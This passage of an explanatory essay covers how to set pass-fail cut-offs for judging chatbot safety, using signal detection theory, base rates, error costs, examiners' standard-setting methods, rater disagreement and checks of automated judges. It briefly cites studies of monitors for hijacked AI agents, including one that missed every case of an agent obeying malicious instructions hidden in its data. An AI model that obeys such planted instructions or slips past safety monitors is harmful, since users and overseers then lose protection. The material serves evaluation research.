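Ana and Ben have a d′ of 1.81. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's everyday answers contain an error, so the odds of a sound answer to a failure are 99 to 1. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, LR* is 99/50 = 1.98, and the best criterion is ln(1.98)/1.81 = +0.38, which is Ben's. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much, LR* is 0.099 and the best criterion is −1.28. For 10,000 answers, of which 100 are failures, the results would be:

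| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Failures caught | Sound answers failed | "Fail" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.54 | 5 | 3 | 64% |
| 50 | +0.38 | 70 | 990 | 7% |
| 1,000 | −1.28 | 99 | 6,390 | 1.5% |

With the cut-off at −1.28, the reader catches about 99% of failures but also fails about 65% of sound answers. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a reader using the best cut-off lets 95 failures through, because most answers that look suspicious are sound.

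When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, an answer is worth failing once the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%, so the 7% in the middle row is not a reason to tighten the criterion. Ana's criterion would do more harm than Ben's here, because her mistakes would be as bad as 3,470 false alarms, compared with 2,490 for his.

Correct verdicts can have costs too, so the cut-off should reflect how much each mistake adds. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) uses published costs for lead-poisoning tests. A missed case cost $6,159 and a correctly diagnosed one $4,361, while a false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear $63. A miss therefore added $1,798 and a false alarm $105, a ratio of about 17. Treating correct results as free would have raised the ratio to 37. Similarly, blocking a bad answer prevents less than its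 full harm if people get the same advice elsewhere.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Even when a test is accurate, most of its alarms are false if failures are rare enough. Swets and colleagues give the example of a company that screens its employees for HIV, about 0.3% of whom are infected. Six out of seven employees who test positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test would not have the virus. Similarly, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that if 1% of images were AI-generated, nearly nine in ten alerts from one combination of detectors would be false.

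Even a low false-alarm rate can create a large workload. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) describe a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-alarm rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to analysts every day. People may also stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong, which makes each additional false alarm more harmful. Swets and colleagues report that US aviation officials once ordered airlines to switch off collision-warning devices because the devices were distracting pilots and air traffic controllers.

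The cut-off should therefore change with the base rate. Manufacturers of HIV tests chose cut-offs for screening donated blood, and these stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the best cut-off would be at a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 for the donors and about 1 for the clinic visitors.

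An AI developer can make the same mistake by tuning a cut-off on a test set. Half of the answers Ana and Ben read contained errors. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion for that set is −2.16. Applied to real answers, that criterion would fail about 90% of the sound ones.

A false-alarm rate should also specify its unit, such as a single step or a whole task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent steps will interrupt 40% of harmless tasks. Shao (2026), in *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop*, found a similar effect in checks that reject a floor plan because of its worst room. Cut-offs that rejected 5% of real rooms would have rejected about 30% of real plans.

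### Three policies

Minimising expected cost is only one way to choose a cut-off. Under the Neyman–Pearson approach, the developer sets the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and catches as many failures as possible within it. The developer can instead cap the miss rate and minimise false alarms. *Gravitational-Wave Data Analysis. Formalism and Sample Applications* (2007) notes that the cost-based and Neyman–Pearson approaches both lead to a test on the likelihood ratio, with different cut-offs. It recommends Neyman–Pearson when assigning costs is impossible or undesirable.

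For the chatbot, with a d′ of 1.81 and a base rate of 1%, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Criterion | Failures caught | Sound answers failed | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, if a miss costs 50 false alarms | +0.38 | 70% | 10% | 50 |
| At most 5% false alarms | +0.74 | 57% | 5% | 26 |
| At most 1% false alarms | +1.42 | 30% | 1% | 8 |
| At most 5% misses | −0.74 | 95% | 43% | 380 |

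Many of the 2026 papers on AI monitors and detectors fix the false-alarm rate. For example, in *ArtifactBench*, a comparison of detectors for AI-generated music, Oh (2026) set aside some calibration tracks and looked for cut-offs that flagged no more than 5% of the human-made ones. Oh then chose whichever of these cut-offs caught the most AI-generated music and froze it before running a sealed test. Freezing the cut-off prevents a researcher from picking the one that makes the test results look best.

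A fixed cut-off can still miss its target false-alarm rate on new material. One detector in Oh's test wrongly flagged 2.0% of the human-made tracks from one collection and 21.1% from another. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), safety classifiers with a target false-alarm rate of 5% had rates of 17% to 20% on new data.

The calibration set may also be too small. Gao shows that a developer needs at least 59 independent sound cases to be 95% confident of keeping false alarms to 5%. Even with the cut-off at the highest score among the sound cases, a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have a 0.95ⁿ chance of producing no false alarms in n cases, and this chance first falls below 5% at n = 59. One of Gao's calibration sets had only 23 sound cases, so the procedure did not set a cut-off. Oh's had 45 human-made tracks, which is also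 too few for such a guarantee.

Automated judges that use only a few distinct scores also make it hard to hit a target false-alarm rate. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each email was phishing, and it used only 11 different values. A cut-off chosen on validation data for a 1% false-alarm rate gave 4% on the test data. The researchers then chose a cut-off by ranking scores from a separate set of legitimate emails, with a correction for the size of the set. False alarms fell to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a judge with whole-number scores flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless records, although a 1% limit allowed 38. Many records had the same score, so the next lower cut-off would have exceeded the limit.

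Choosing a cut-off to limit false alarms does not limit misses. Gao tested a monitor that reads an AI agent's internal activity to predict whether it will obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. The monitor had an AUC of 0.92, but with a cut-off meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The false-alarm limit may also be wrong given how serious each kind of error is. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated that acting on the alarms from one robot-failure monitor would bring a net benefit only if the false-alarm rate were below about 1%, but the actual rate was 7.25%.

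A developer who is mainly worried about misses can choose a cut-off that fixes the miss rate instead. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) sets cut-offs to catch 80% of attacks. With attacks in 2% of cases, one detector gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Another gave about three, but it caught only 68% of attacks on the test. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) can be calibrated to limit either misses or false alerts. Limiting misses requires a set of known failures, and rare failures are much harder to collect than sound cases.

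The cost-based policy is the only one of the three that uses the base rate and the costs directly. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), on inspecting structures without damaging them, gives an example in which the best cut-off had an expected cost of €1.4 million, compared with €1.9 million for another cut-off. The best cut-off differed from the one with the highest balanced accuracy, the measure Han and colleagues used for their automated judge. With a 1% base rate, maximising balanced accuracy amounts to assuming that a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

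### A third verdict

A developer can use two cut-offs, so that answers with low scores pass, answers with high scores fail, and those in between get a third verdict, "test further". *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two such cut-offs for doctors, expressed as probabilities that the patient has the disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without more tests above the upper one, and test in between.

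The middle zone is worthwhile if reviewing the answers in it costs less than the mistakes the review prevents. Suppose a pharmacist's review is always right and costs a fifth as much as a false alarm, while a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. Review then costs less than passing an answer if the chance of an error is above 0.4%, and less than failing it if the chance is below 80%. Of 10,000 answers, the pharmacist would review about 3,500. The total cost would fall from the equivalent of 2,490 false alarms to about 1,100.

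The middle zone must also be wide enough to allow for measurement error. Suppose the cut-off is a danger score of 60, and repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 4 points. An answer whose true score is 60 will score above 66.6 only 5% of the time and below 53.4 another 5%, so the zone should run from about 53 to 67. If misses are much worse than false alarms, the developer could allow a 1% chance of error on the "pass" side and 10% on the "fail" side, which would move the zone to 51 to 65.

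Averaging four independent scores halves the random error and narrows the original zone to 57–63. It does not remove a bias that all four scores share, so the further test should use new evidence, such as the pharmacist's opinion. The cut-off may also be uncertain. If it comes from only 140 panel votes and has a standard error of about 2 points, the combined error for a single score is √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 points, and the zone should extend 7.4 points either side of 60.

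*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) shows how the middle zone between two cut-offs can be too narrow. The check reads a model's internal activity for signs that someone has removed its safety training. A model passes above 3.5 on the check's scale and is "critical" below 2.0. The researchers set these cut-offs using midpoints between groups in a sample of 14 models. When they recalculated with one model left out at a time, the pass cut-off varied from 2.97 to 4.55, a range wider than the middle zone.

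The same reasoning applies to whole versions of the chatbot. Suppose the developer's limit is a 5% failure rate and, with a cut-off of 70, version A fails on 4% of 1,000 answers and version B on 6%. The 95% intervals are about 3.0% to 5.4% for A and 4.7% to 7.7% for B. Both intervals include the limit, so both versions belong in the middle zone. If A's rate stayed at 4%, about 1,800 answers would bring its whole interval below the limit.

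Someone must also decide what happens during the further test. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate cut-offs for allowing and refusing requests, and keeps a model's first response unless there is strong evidence against it. A developer who is more worried about misses could hold back uncertain answers until the pharmacist has read them.

### When nobody knows the costs

A serious objection to the cost-based policy is that nobody knows the numbers it needs for catastrophic failures. A developer can count dosing errors, but not how often a chatbot's answers would help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. People also disagree about how many useful answers it would be worth blocking to prevent one. Kaivanto and Steel quote a related concern from the philosopher Heather Douglas, that even abundant evidence may not bring people to agree when they dispute both the starting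 probabilities and what the evidence means.

The developer can replace each unknown number with a range. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for base rates, which are rarely known precisely. With a d′ of 1.81, the lowest-cost policy would fail these shares of sound answers:

| Base rate of failures | Miss costs 50 false alarms | Miss costs 1,000 | Miss costs 100,000 |
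|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 18% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.006% | 1.5% | 64% |

These ranges are too wide to settle on a cut-off. In the table, dividing the base rate by ten has almost the same effect as dividing the cost ratio by ten, so the developer can start by narrowing the range for whichever is easier to estimate. A more sensitive test would also help. With a d′ of 4, the nine values would run from 0.04% to 39%.

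The developer can also work backwards from a proposed cut-off, even one chosen out of habit, to the cost ratio that would justify it. Kaivanto and Steel do this for the 5% significance level that many scientists use. For the chatbot, allowing 1% false alarms makes sense if a miss is about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. If the base rate were 10%, the same limit would make sense only if a miss were less bad than a false alarm. A developer who can't say whether a miss is 100 or 10,000 times as bad can still reject both ratios, because both are below 100.

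Doctors make similar choices without stating how bad they consider each error. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* reports that many would treat a suspected blood clot in the lung at a probability of 5% to 10% if the patient could not have the definitive test. This implies that they consider failing to treat a real clot 9 to 19 times as bad as treating a patient who doesn't have one. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) observes that decision makers in health care are often unaware of the ratio behind their cut-off, or reluctant to reveal it. Calculating the ratio gives patients, or a chatbot's users, a specific figure to dispute.

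Kaivanto and Steel caution that the implied ratio shows which values would justify a cut-off, and these may not be the values that the people who chose it had in mind. Calculating the ratio also requires the base rate. Without it, the cut-off gives only a combination of the base rate and the costs.

Still, this reply works well for common failures such as dosing errors. The developer can sample everyday answers to estimate the base rate, ask pharmacists and users about the costs, and check whether the verdict changes across the plausible estimates.

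The case for setting the cut-off by expected cost is much weaker for catastrophes. If a developer checks 3,000 answers and finds no catastrophic failure, the base rate is probably below 0.1%, but it could be one in a million or zero. When the cut-off is extreme, the results also depend on the far tails of the bell curves, where there are hardly any data. Attackers may change their requests once they learn what gets blocked, so the base rate may depend on the cut-off. Expected cost is an average over many decisions, so it may be a poor guide to a loss nobody could recover from. If plausible costs imply failing 95% of sound answers, the developer probably needs a better test, or should not offer that kind of answer at all.

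## Noticeable, unacceptable and harmful

Before anyone can calculate the consequences of errors, someone has to say which answers are failures. The developer often has to rely on what people notice or object to, which may be very different from what would harm them.

### Three boundaries

A flaw becomes noticeable at the level where observers can tell flawed answers from sound ones at a stated rate. Like the just-noticeable difference (JND), this boundary depends on what people can detect, not on what they mind. An answer becomes unacceptable when a stated share of people would reject it, which also depends on their standards. It becomes harmful when acting on it leaves people worse off, at a stated rate, than they would have been without it.

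The chatbot could produce answers that fall on different sides of these boundaries:

| Answer | Do lay readers notice the flaw? | Do they reject the answer? | Does following it injure anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice on a headache, with "paracetamol" misspelt | Usually | Rarely | No |
| Correct advice on head lice, with a sneer about the user's hygiene | Yes | Usually | No |
| Advice to take methotrexate for arthritis every day instead of once a week | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, and it can kill |

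Most tablets are daily, so the methotrexate answer looks ordinary. A lay panel would pass it almost unanimously, and the developer would see excellent agreement and no sign of trouble. (Someone might count the sneer as a harm too, if it upset people or stopped them asking for help. A developer should say which harms the boundary covers.)

People can't reject an answer for a flaw they haven't noticed, so a panel's threshold for rejecting one kind of error is rarely below its threshold for detecting it. The threshold for harm can fall above or below either. In the series of answers that overstate the paracetamol limit by increasing amounts, telling panellists the correct limit would lower their thresholds for noticing and rejecting an error, but would not change the dose that damages the liver.

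### The argument from human judgment

A developer who takes a cut-off from a panel's votes is relying on an argument like this:

1. A failure is an answer that competent judges would reject.
2. Researchers can measure which answers competent judges reject.
3. Therefore the boundary that researchers measure is the boundary between passing and failing.

The definition of failure is hard to fault when it is applied to tone and courtesy. If nearly everyone who reads the head-lice answer finds it insulting, then it is insulting, and no further test could show otherwise.

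The definition works less well for the methotrexate answer. Pharmacists reject it because it is dangerous, and it would still be dangerous if they all passed it, so their votes are fallible evidence of harm. The developer could define a competent judge as someone who rejects harmful answers, but would then need to know which answers are harmful before choosing the judges.

The quality of the evidence depends on whether the judges can see the consequences. Pharmacists know a lot about overdoses from decades of recorded cases. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that mental health is harder because the effects of a response can take months to appear and the same words may help one person and harm another. It cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. *Evaluating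 Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that people who label outputs are outside the conversation, so their labels can't show what a user would go on to do with an answer.

When researchers measure a panel's rejections, the resulting curve shows only what that panel would reject under one set of instructions. The developer still has to pick a percentage on the curve. For rudeness, the curve may be all the developer needs. For dosing errors, it is useful if the panel knows about doses. It may be of very little use for harms that nobody can see at the time of judging.

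### How examiners set pass marks

Examiners have spent decades turning human judgments into pass marks, a practice they call standard setting. The most widely used method of the 1990s, according to Cizek (1996), in *Setting Passing Scores*, was one that Angoff described in 1971. Panellists imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass, and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates:

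C = p̄₁ + p̄₂ + … + p̄ₙ

Here p̄ᵢ is the panel's average estimate for question i, and n is the number of questions.

The developer could use the Angoff method to replace the 5% allowance for failed answers, which so far has had no justification. Suppose three pharmacists imagine 100 chatbots that are only just safe enough to release, and estimate how many would answer each of five test questions safely:

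| Question | Pharmacist 1 | Pharmacist 2 | Pharmacist 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild headache | 100 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Ibuprofen with a blood thinner | 95 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Missed contraceptive pill | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| Paracetamol with a cold remedy | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Insulin while ill | 100 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| Pass mark out of 5 | 4.75 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 4.52 |

The pass mark is 4.52 out of 5, or 90.4%, so on a longer test with the same mix of questions a chatbot could fail on up to 9.6% of answers and still pass. With the cut-off for a single answer at a danger score of 50, version B fails on 8% of answers and would pass. The limit would be 5% if it were based on the first pharmacist's estimates alone, so version B would not pass, and 14.2% if it were based on the third's.

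Panellists usually give estimates in two or more rounds and see one another's figures in between. Cizek prints the estimates of 13 panellists for a 10-question test. Their pass marks ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, when the average was 73.8%. Cizek rounds the average up to 8 questions out of 10, which is slightly stricter than any panellist had recommended in the second round. The narrower range is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panellists were no longer judging independently. Research that Cizek summarises suggests that discussion can push people towards more extreme positions, especially when they learn the group's average.

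A deeper problem is that people may not be able to imagine a borderline candidate accurately. A 1993 report from the US National Academy of Education doubted that they could and called the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed", though Cizek noted that researchers had hardly tested the claim. The problem is probably worse for AI, because pharmacists have met barely competent trainees but few have encountered a barely safe chatbot, which might fail on questions that any trainee would find easy.

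In the bookmark method, panellists get a booklet of questions in order of difficulty. Each marks the first question that a borderline student would have less than a two-thirds chance of answering correctly. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Setting Performance Standards*, compare this to a classic psychophysics experiment, in which a stimulus changes gradually until the observer notices a difference. The comparison fits the procedure better than it fits the judgment. Panellists mark where the questions become too hard for someone who deserves to pass, rather than where they become noticeably harder, so the mark depends on what panellists think passing should require as well as on how difficult they perceive the questions to be.

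The two-thirds figure is another choice of percentage. In the simplest statistical model of test questions, the ability a student needs for a chance p of success is

ability = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p))

The last term is 0.71 for p = 0.67 and zero for p = 0.5. If the markers stay where they are, changing p from 0.67 to 0.5 lowers the pass mark by 0.71 units of ability. Panellists might move their markers to compensate, but Cizek and colleagues left open how well people understand and apply the value of p they are given.

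For the chatbot, the booklet would list answers in order of danger score, and each panellist would mark the first one they would reject. This saves many votes, but it works only if the automated judge has ordered the answers correctly.

Two other methods start from real performances. In the borderline-group method, panellists identify the candidates they consider borderline, and the median score of those candidates becomes the pass mark. If pharmacists judged five answers to be borderline, and these had danger scores of 44, 52, 57, 61 and 70, the cut-off would be 57. One risk is that panellists call a case borderline because they know too little about it.

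In the contrasting-groups method, panellists sort candidates into competent and not competent without using the test scores. The examiner then plots the share judged competent at each score and usually puts the pass mark where a smoothed curve crosses 50%. This curve is the panel's psychometric function, and its 50% point gives the same cut-off of 60. In a variant, the examiner picks the score that produces the fewest wrong classifications, which is close to what Han and colleagues did for their smart-glasses judge.

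Formal standard setting still seems to be rare on AI benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argued that researchers should compare systems with a fixed, sufficient standard instead of with one another, partly because the few leading models do not form a stable population. The closest recent use is in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), where Peh, Dodgson and colleagues describe an examination of how well people work with an AI assistant. They borrow Angoff's imaginary person to help define a serious failure, using a competent person working without AI as the reference point.

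In that test, a serious failure limits the candidate's score however good the rest of the work is. Peh and colleagues note that some licensing examinations likewise fail anyone who makes a critical error. The chatbot's pass mark needs a similar rule, because otherwise a thousand good answers about headaches could make up for a deadly one about insulin.

### Are pass marks arbitrary?

*Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976; published in 1978) is the best-known attack on standard setting. Glass argued that most skills vary continuously from none to excellent, so there is no point where competence begins. For any minimum typing speed set for secretaries, some secretary does the job while typing more slowly. Every method Glass examined for setting a pass mark was either openly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises, including methods based on the costs of error, because someone has to choose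 those costs.

Glass also had evidence that the methods disagree. In a 1976 study, eight panellists set a pass mark for the same 180-question professional examination in two ways. They arrived at 69% by sorting the questions by difficulty and relevance, and at 46% by crossing out the wrong options that a borderline candidate could rule out. Assuming questions of average difficulty and a bell curve of scores, Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63% at the lower one.

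Popham replied that a standard can depend on judgment without being capricious, because educators can look at the questions, consider the consequences and reach a defensible figure. Shepard, in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980), calls this the most widely adopted reply. She accepted it but denied that it refuted Glass, since candidates just above and just below even a careful pass mark are almost indistinguishable. Popham and others also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard thought this was true only where someone would have to make a pass-fail decision anyway and the benefits outweighed the harm of misclassifying people. Dorn, in *Cut scores and democracy*, reads Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven as justifying cut-offs by their use in improving education, not by their technical merits.

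Kane gave up the idea of a correct pass mark. *Standard Setting 101* (Kane and Kane, 2018) argues that standards are "set", not "found", so a pass mark should be judged by whether it achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks. It compares the task to choosing the dose of a drug. Research on how patients respond can show that a dose is far too low or needlessly high, but it usually leaves a range in between where someone has to weigh the benefits against the side effects. When a committee at the US National Institutes of Health changed the cut-offs for body mass index in 1998, almost 30 million Americans were newly classified as overweight. The committee used its judgment, but clinical research supported the general location of the new cut-offs.

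The panel's curve shows that a cut-off of 20 is too low for the chatbot, because it would fail many answers that nobody minds, and that 95 is too high, because it would pass answers that nearly everyone rejects. Between 51 and 69, the share of rejections rises from 25% to 75%, and the curve isn't enough to settle where in that range the cut-off should be. Different authorities can reasonably choose different points in such a range. Passing scores on one part of the US bar examination, which is scored from 0 to 200, ranged from 129 to 145 depending on the jurisdiction, according to an article in The Bar Examiner, a journal on admission to the legal profession.

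One of Glass's own examples suggests a partial answer to the objection. Toxicologists once spoke of a "minimal lethal dose", as if one dose killed and a slightly smaller one did not. Glass quotes a 1927 paper by Trevan that rejected this idea and introduced the LD50, which replaced the supposed boundary with a stated percentage. A developer can do the same by reporting that half of a named panel rejects answers scoring 60. That figure is not arbitrary, because other researchers can repeat the measurement to check whether it is wrong, but using it as the pass mark is still a policy decision.

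Glass's objection is strongest where the developer doesn't need a pass-fail verdict. Shepard pointed out that evaluating a school's programme does not require sorting its pupils into passes and failures. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know how version B differs from version A learns more from the full table of danger scores than from two failure rates. But a release decision does require a verdict, because the developer must either release the model or not, and a developer who refuses to name a cut-off still uses one without disclosing it.

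### When people disagree

A panel's curve can be shallow because each panellist is unsure or because confident panellists disagree. The developer can distinguish these cases only by collecting repeated judgments from the same people. Besides running separate staircases, the developer can ask each panellist to read a second, closely matched answer some days after the first. If the first answer split the panel evenly, unsure panellists will give the second one the same label about half the time, while confident panellists will always do so. Clearer instructions or more information might help an unsure panel but may do nothing for a confident one.

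Studies of AI safety ratings suggest that confident disagreement is common. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 answers from four chatbots on eight factors. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when ratings differ because the answers differ, and near 0 when they differ because of the raters or chance. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. A value of 0.09 is poor agreement on any scale, although *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a similar scale, borrowed from behavioural science, has no special authority in AI evaluation.

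The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention-deficit disorder. Their differences were also systematic, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different approaches to clinical work. One put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. When one psychiatrist rates an answer 1 and another rates it 5, the average is 3, even though neither thought the answer was middling. Interviews are weaker evidence than repeated ratings, since people can come up with a philosophy to explain a hasty score, but haste would not produce such consistent gaps.

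Some raters are stricter than others. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), people rated dialogues with recommendation chatbots. For most qualities, single-rater agreement was zero until the researchers adjusted for each person's strictness. Raters tended to agree on which dialogues were better but gave them different scores. A panel like this could rank a chatbot's answers well and still have no common cut-off, so whether an answer passes may depend on who reads it.

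*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a similar contrast in 594 people's ratings of doctors' conversations. Raters lacked consensus, but each tended to give similar scores to similar questions about the same text. This shows that their opinions were consistent within a sitting, but not that they would hold the same opinions a week later.

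### Raters' backgrounds

Part of the disagreement is related to people's backgrounds. In the DICES dataset, 173 raters in the United States and India judged the safety of 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. *SimBench* (2025) reports an average of 72 responses per question, enough to compare groups on a single conversation. In one conversation, the chatbot tells a user, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though", and raters say whether the reply is unsafe for any reason. Jafari and colleagues cite the finding that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement in these data.

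*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) later found similar patterns for AI-generated images. Raters trained on a safety policy judged bias more like Black raters than like other groups, and Latino raters disagreed more about explicit content. The researchers had no demographic information about the policy-trained raters, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from training rather than experience.

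The wording of the question also affects the threshold. *Just a strange pic* (2025) asked raters how harmful an image was to themselves and to others. They rated harm to themselves lower, and the gap was larger among White raters than among non-White raters. Women's harm scores also differed from men's. A developer who asks "Would this harm you?" will therefore get a more permissive threshold than one who asks "Would this harm anyone?", and the size of the difference will vary between groups of raters.

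A difference between groups doesn't show which group is right. A developer should therefore report who was on the panel and check whether the verdict on a model changes when one group's votes count for more.

### Whose judgment should count?

Lay users are the best judges of whether they find an answer clear, rude or patronising, but they are poor at judging errors they can't see, as the methotrexate answer shows. Experts can see such errors, but they don't always agree about the risks in their subject. Vaccaro and colleagues point to a report in which biosecurity specialists differed widely about the threat from AI.

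People exposed to a harm have their own claim to a say in where the threshold is set. Someone with liver disease has more at stake than a pharmacist in how strictly the chatbot treats paracetamol, though they may know less pharmacology. Those exposed may not be users. If a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, a panel of satisfied users could not speak for the victims, who never read the answer.

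Examiners have faced the same choice. Jaeger proposed drawing a separate sample from every group with a legitimate interest in the result, taking the median pass mark in each, and using the lowest. Cizek observes that this rule involves an unstated assumption about how serious each kind of error is, because the lowest pass mark favours the candidates. On a danger scale, where higher scores are worse, a developer who used the same rule would choose the strictest cut-off instead of the most lenient. If the median cut-off were 65 for lay users, 52 for pharmacists and 45 for people with liver disease, the chatbot would be held to 45.

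It is better to ask each group different questions. Pharmacists can say what is wrong with an answer and what is likely to happen to someone who follows it. Given that information, users and patients can say how much risk they would accept in exchange for useful advice. Neither group has to make the final decision. In professional examinations, the panel only recommends a pass mark, and a board with legal authority adopts, adjusts or rejects it. Kane argued in an earlier article in The Bar Examiner that statistics can inform the decision but those responsible for policy have to make it.

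### How many judgments are enough?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, answers this for studies in which people choose the better of two models' responses. The important quantity is δ, the distance between the true share of votes for one model and an even split. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

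votes. Halving the difference quadruples the number. The same formula applies when a panel votes on whether an answer is acceptable and the developer wants to know which side has the majority:

| True share on the majority side | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 51% | 26,300 |

On the panel's curve, 44% of people would reject the paracetamol answer and 56% would accept it. Twenty people had voted eleven to nine, but the developer would need about 731 people, each voting once, to establish the majority reliably.

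Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate δ before deciding whether a full study is affordable. The estimate will be rough, so a pilot is better for showing that a difference is large than for measuring a small one. In Lee's worked example, 56% of 50 pilot votes favour one model, which implies that the full study needs 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that share runs from about 42% to 70%, so the models could be equal, or 66 votes could be enough.

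Small differences between models are common. Lee examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous responses, and kept only the pairs with at least 200 votes. About 18% of these were within ten percentage points of an even split, and the typical pair in this group would have needed about 500 votes to show a difference. Lee therefore warns against treating an inconclusive result as proof that two models are equally good. Likewise, a panel that fails to find a difference in safety between versions A and B has not shown that they are equally safe. Preferences were more consistent on MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, than on the Arena, where prompts are open-ended. Choosing prompts carefully can therefore reduce the number of votes needed, but the test then covers fewer situations.

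Locating a threshold takes fewer votes than settling a close majority on one answer, because votes on every answer help to fit the curve. About 570 votes spread over the seven danger scores would locate the panel's 50% point to within 2 points either way if the votes were independent, but they aren't when the same people vote many times. Lee found that correlated votes made almost no difference in the Arena data, where people rarely judge the same prompt. That may not hold for a small panel reading a long list of answers.

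Suppose the panellists' personal thresholds have a standard deviation of 10 points, which would account for about half of the spread in the pooled curve. If 20 people read 70 answers each, their 1,400 votes would still leave the estimated threshold uncertain by about ±4.5 points, almost entirely because of which 20 were chosen. If 100 people read six answers each, they would cast only 600 votes, but the uncertainty would fall to about ±2.5 points. Both figures assume that the developer picks people at random from the relevant population, and Cizek notes that real panels often aren't chosen this way.

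## Checking an automated score against human judgments

A human panel can read a few hundred answers, but a developer may need verdicts on millions, so an automated judge has to evaluate most of them. Before relying on its verdicts, the developer should compare them with people's verdicts on the same answers. Image-quality researchers have made this kind of check for decades, because they also use programs to predict human judgments.

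### Measuring how alike two images look

The simplest metric compares two images pixel by pixel, and its scores often don't match what people see. Shifting a detailed photograph slightly to one side changes most of its pixels, but a viewer might not notice.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), introduced in 2018, was an influential attempt to do better. According to *CLPIPS* (2026), a paper on fitting the metric to individual users, LPIPS passes both images through a neural network trained to classify pictures, records the network's activity at several layers, and combines the weighted differences into one distance.

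The weights in LPIPS were chosen to fit human judgments. People saw an original image patch and two distorted copies, and picked the copy that looked closer to the original. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice Data* (Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla, 2024) puts the size of this 2AFC collection at about 187,700 patches with 425 distortions. An earlier collection had 25 original images and 24 distortions. In another LPIPS experiment, people briefly saw pairs of patches and said whether the two were the same, which is closer to a test of the JND.

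DreamSim followed in 2023. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, explain that it joins the features from three networks and defines the distance between two images as

d(x₁, x₂) = 1 − cos(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f(x) is the list of features for image x, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. DreamSim was tuned on another set of 2AFC judgments, and on that set it picks the same image as people about 96% of the time.

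Hepburn and colleagues point out that a percentage of this kind gives a near-tie the same weight as a unanimous vote. Suppose twenty people judge which of two chatbot answers is more dangerous, and they split 19 to 1 on one pair of answers and 11 to 9 on another. One metric predicts that 95% of people will choose the majority's answer on the first pair and 45% on the second. Another metric predicts 45% and 55%. Each matches the majority on one pair, so both score 50%, but on the other pair the first metric is off by only 10 percentage points and the second is off by 50.

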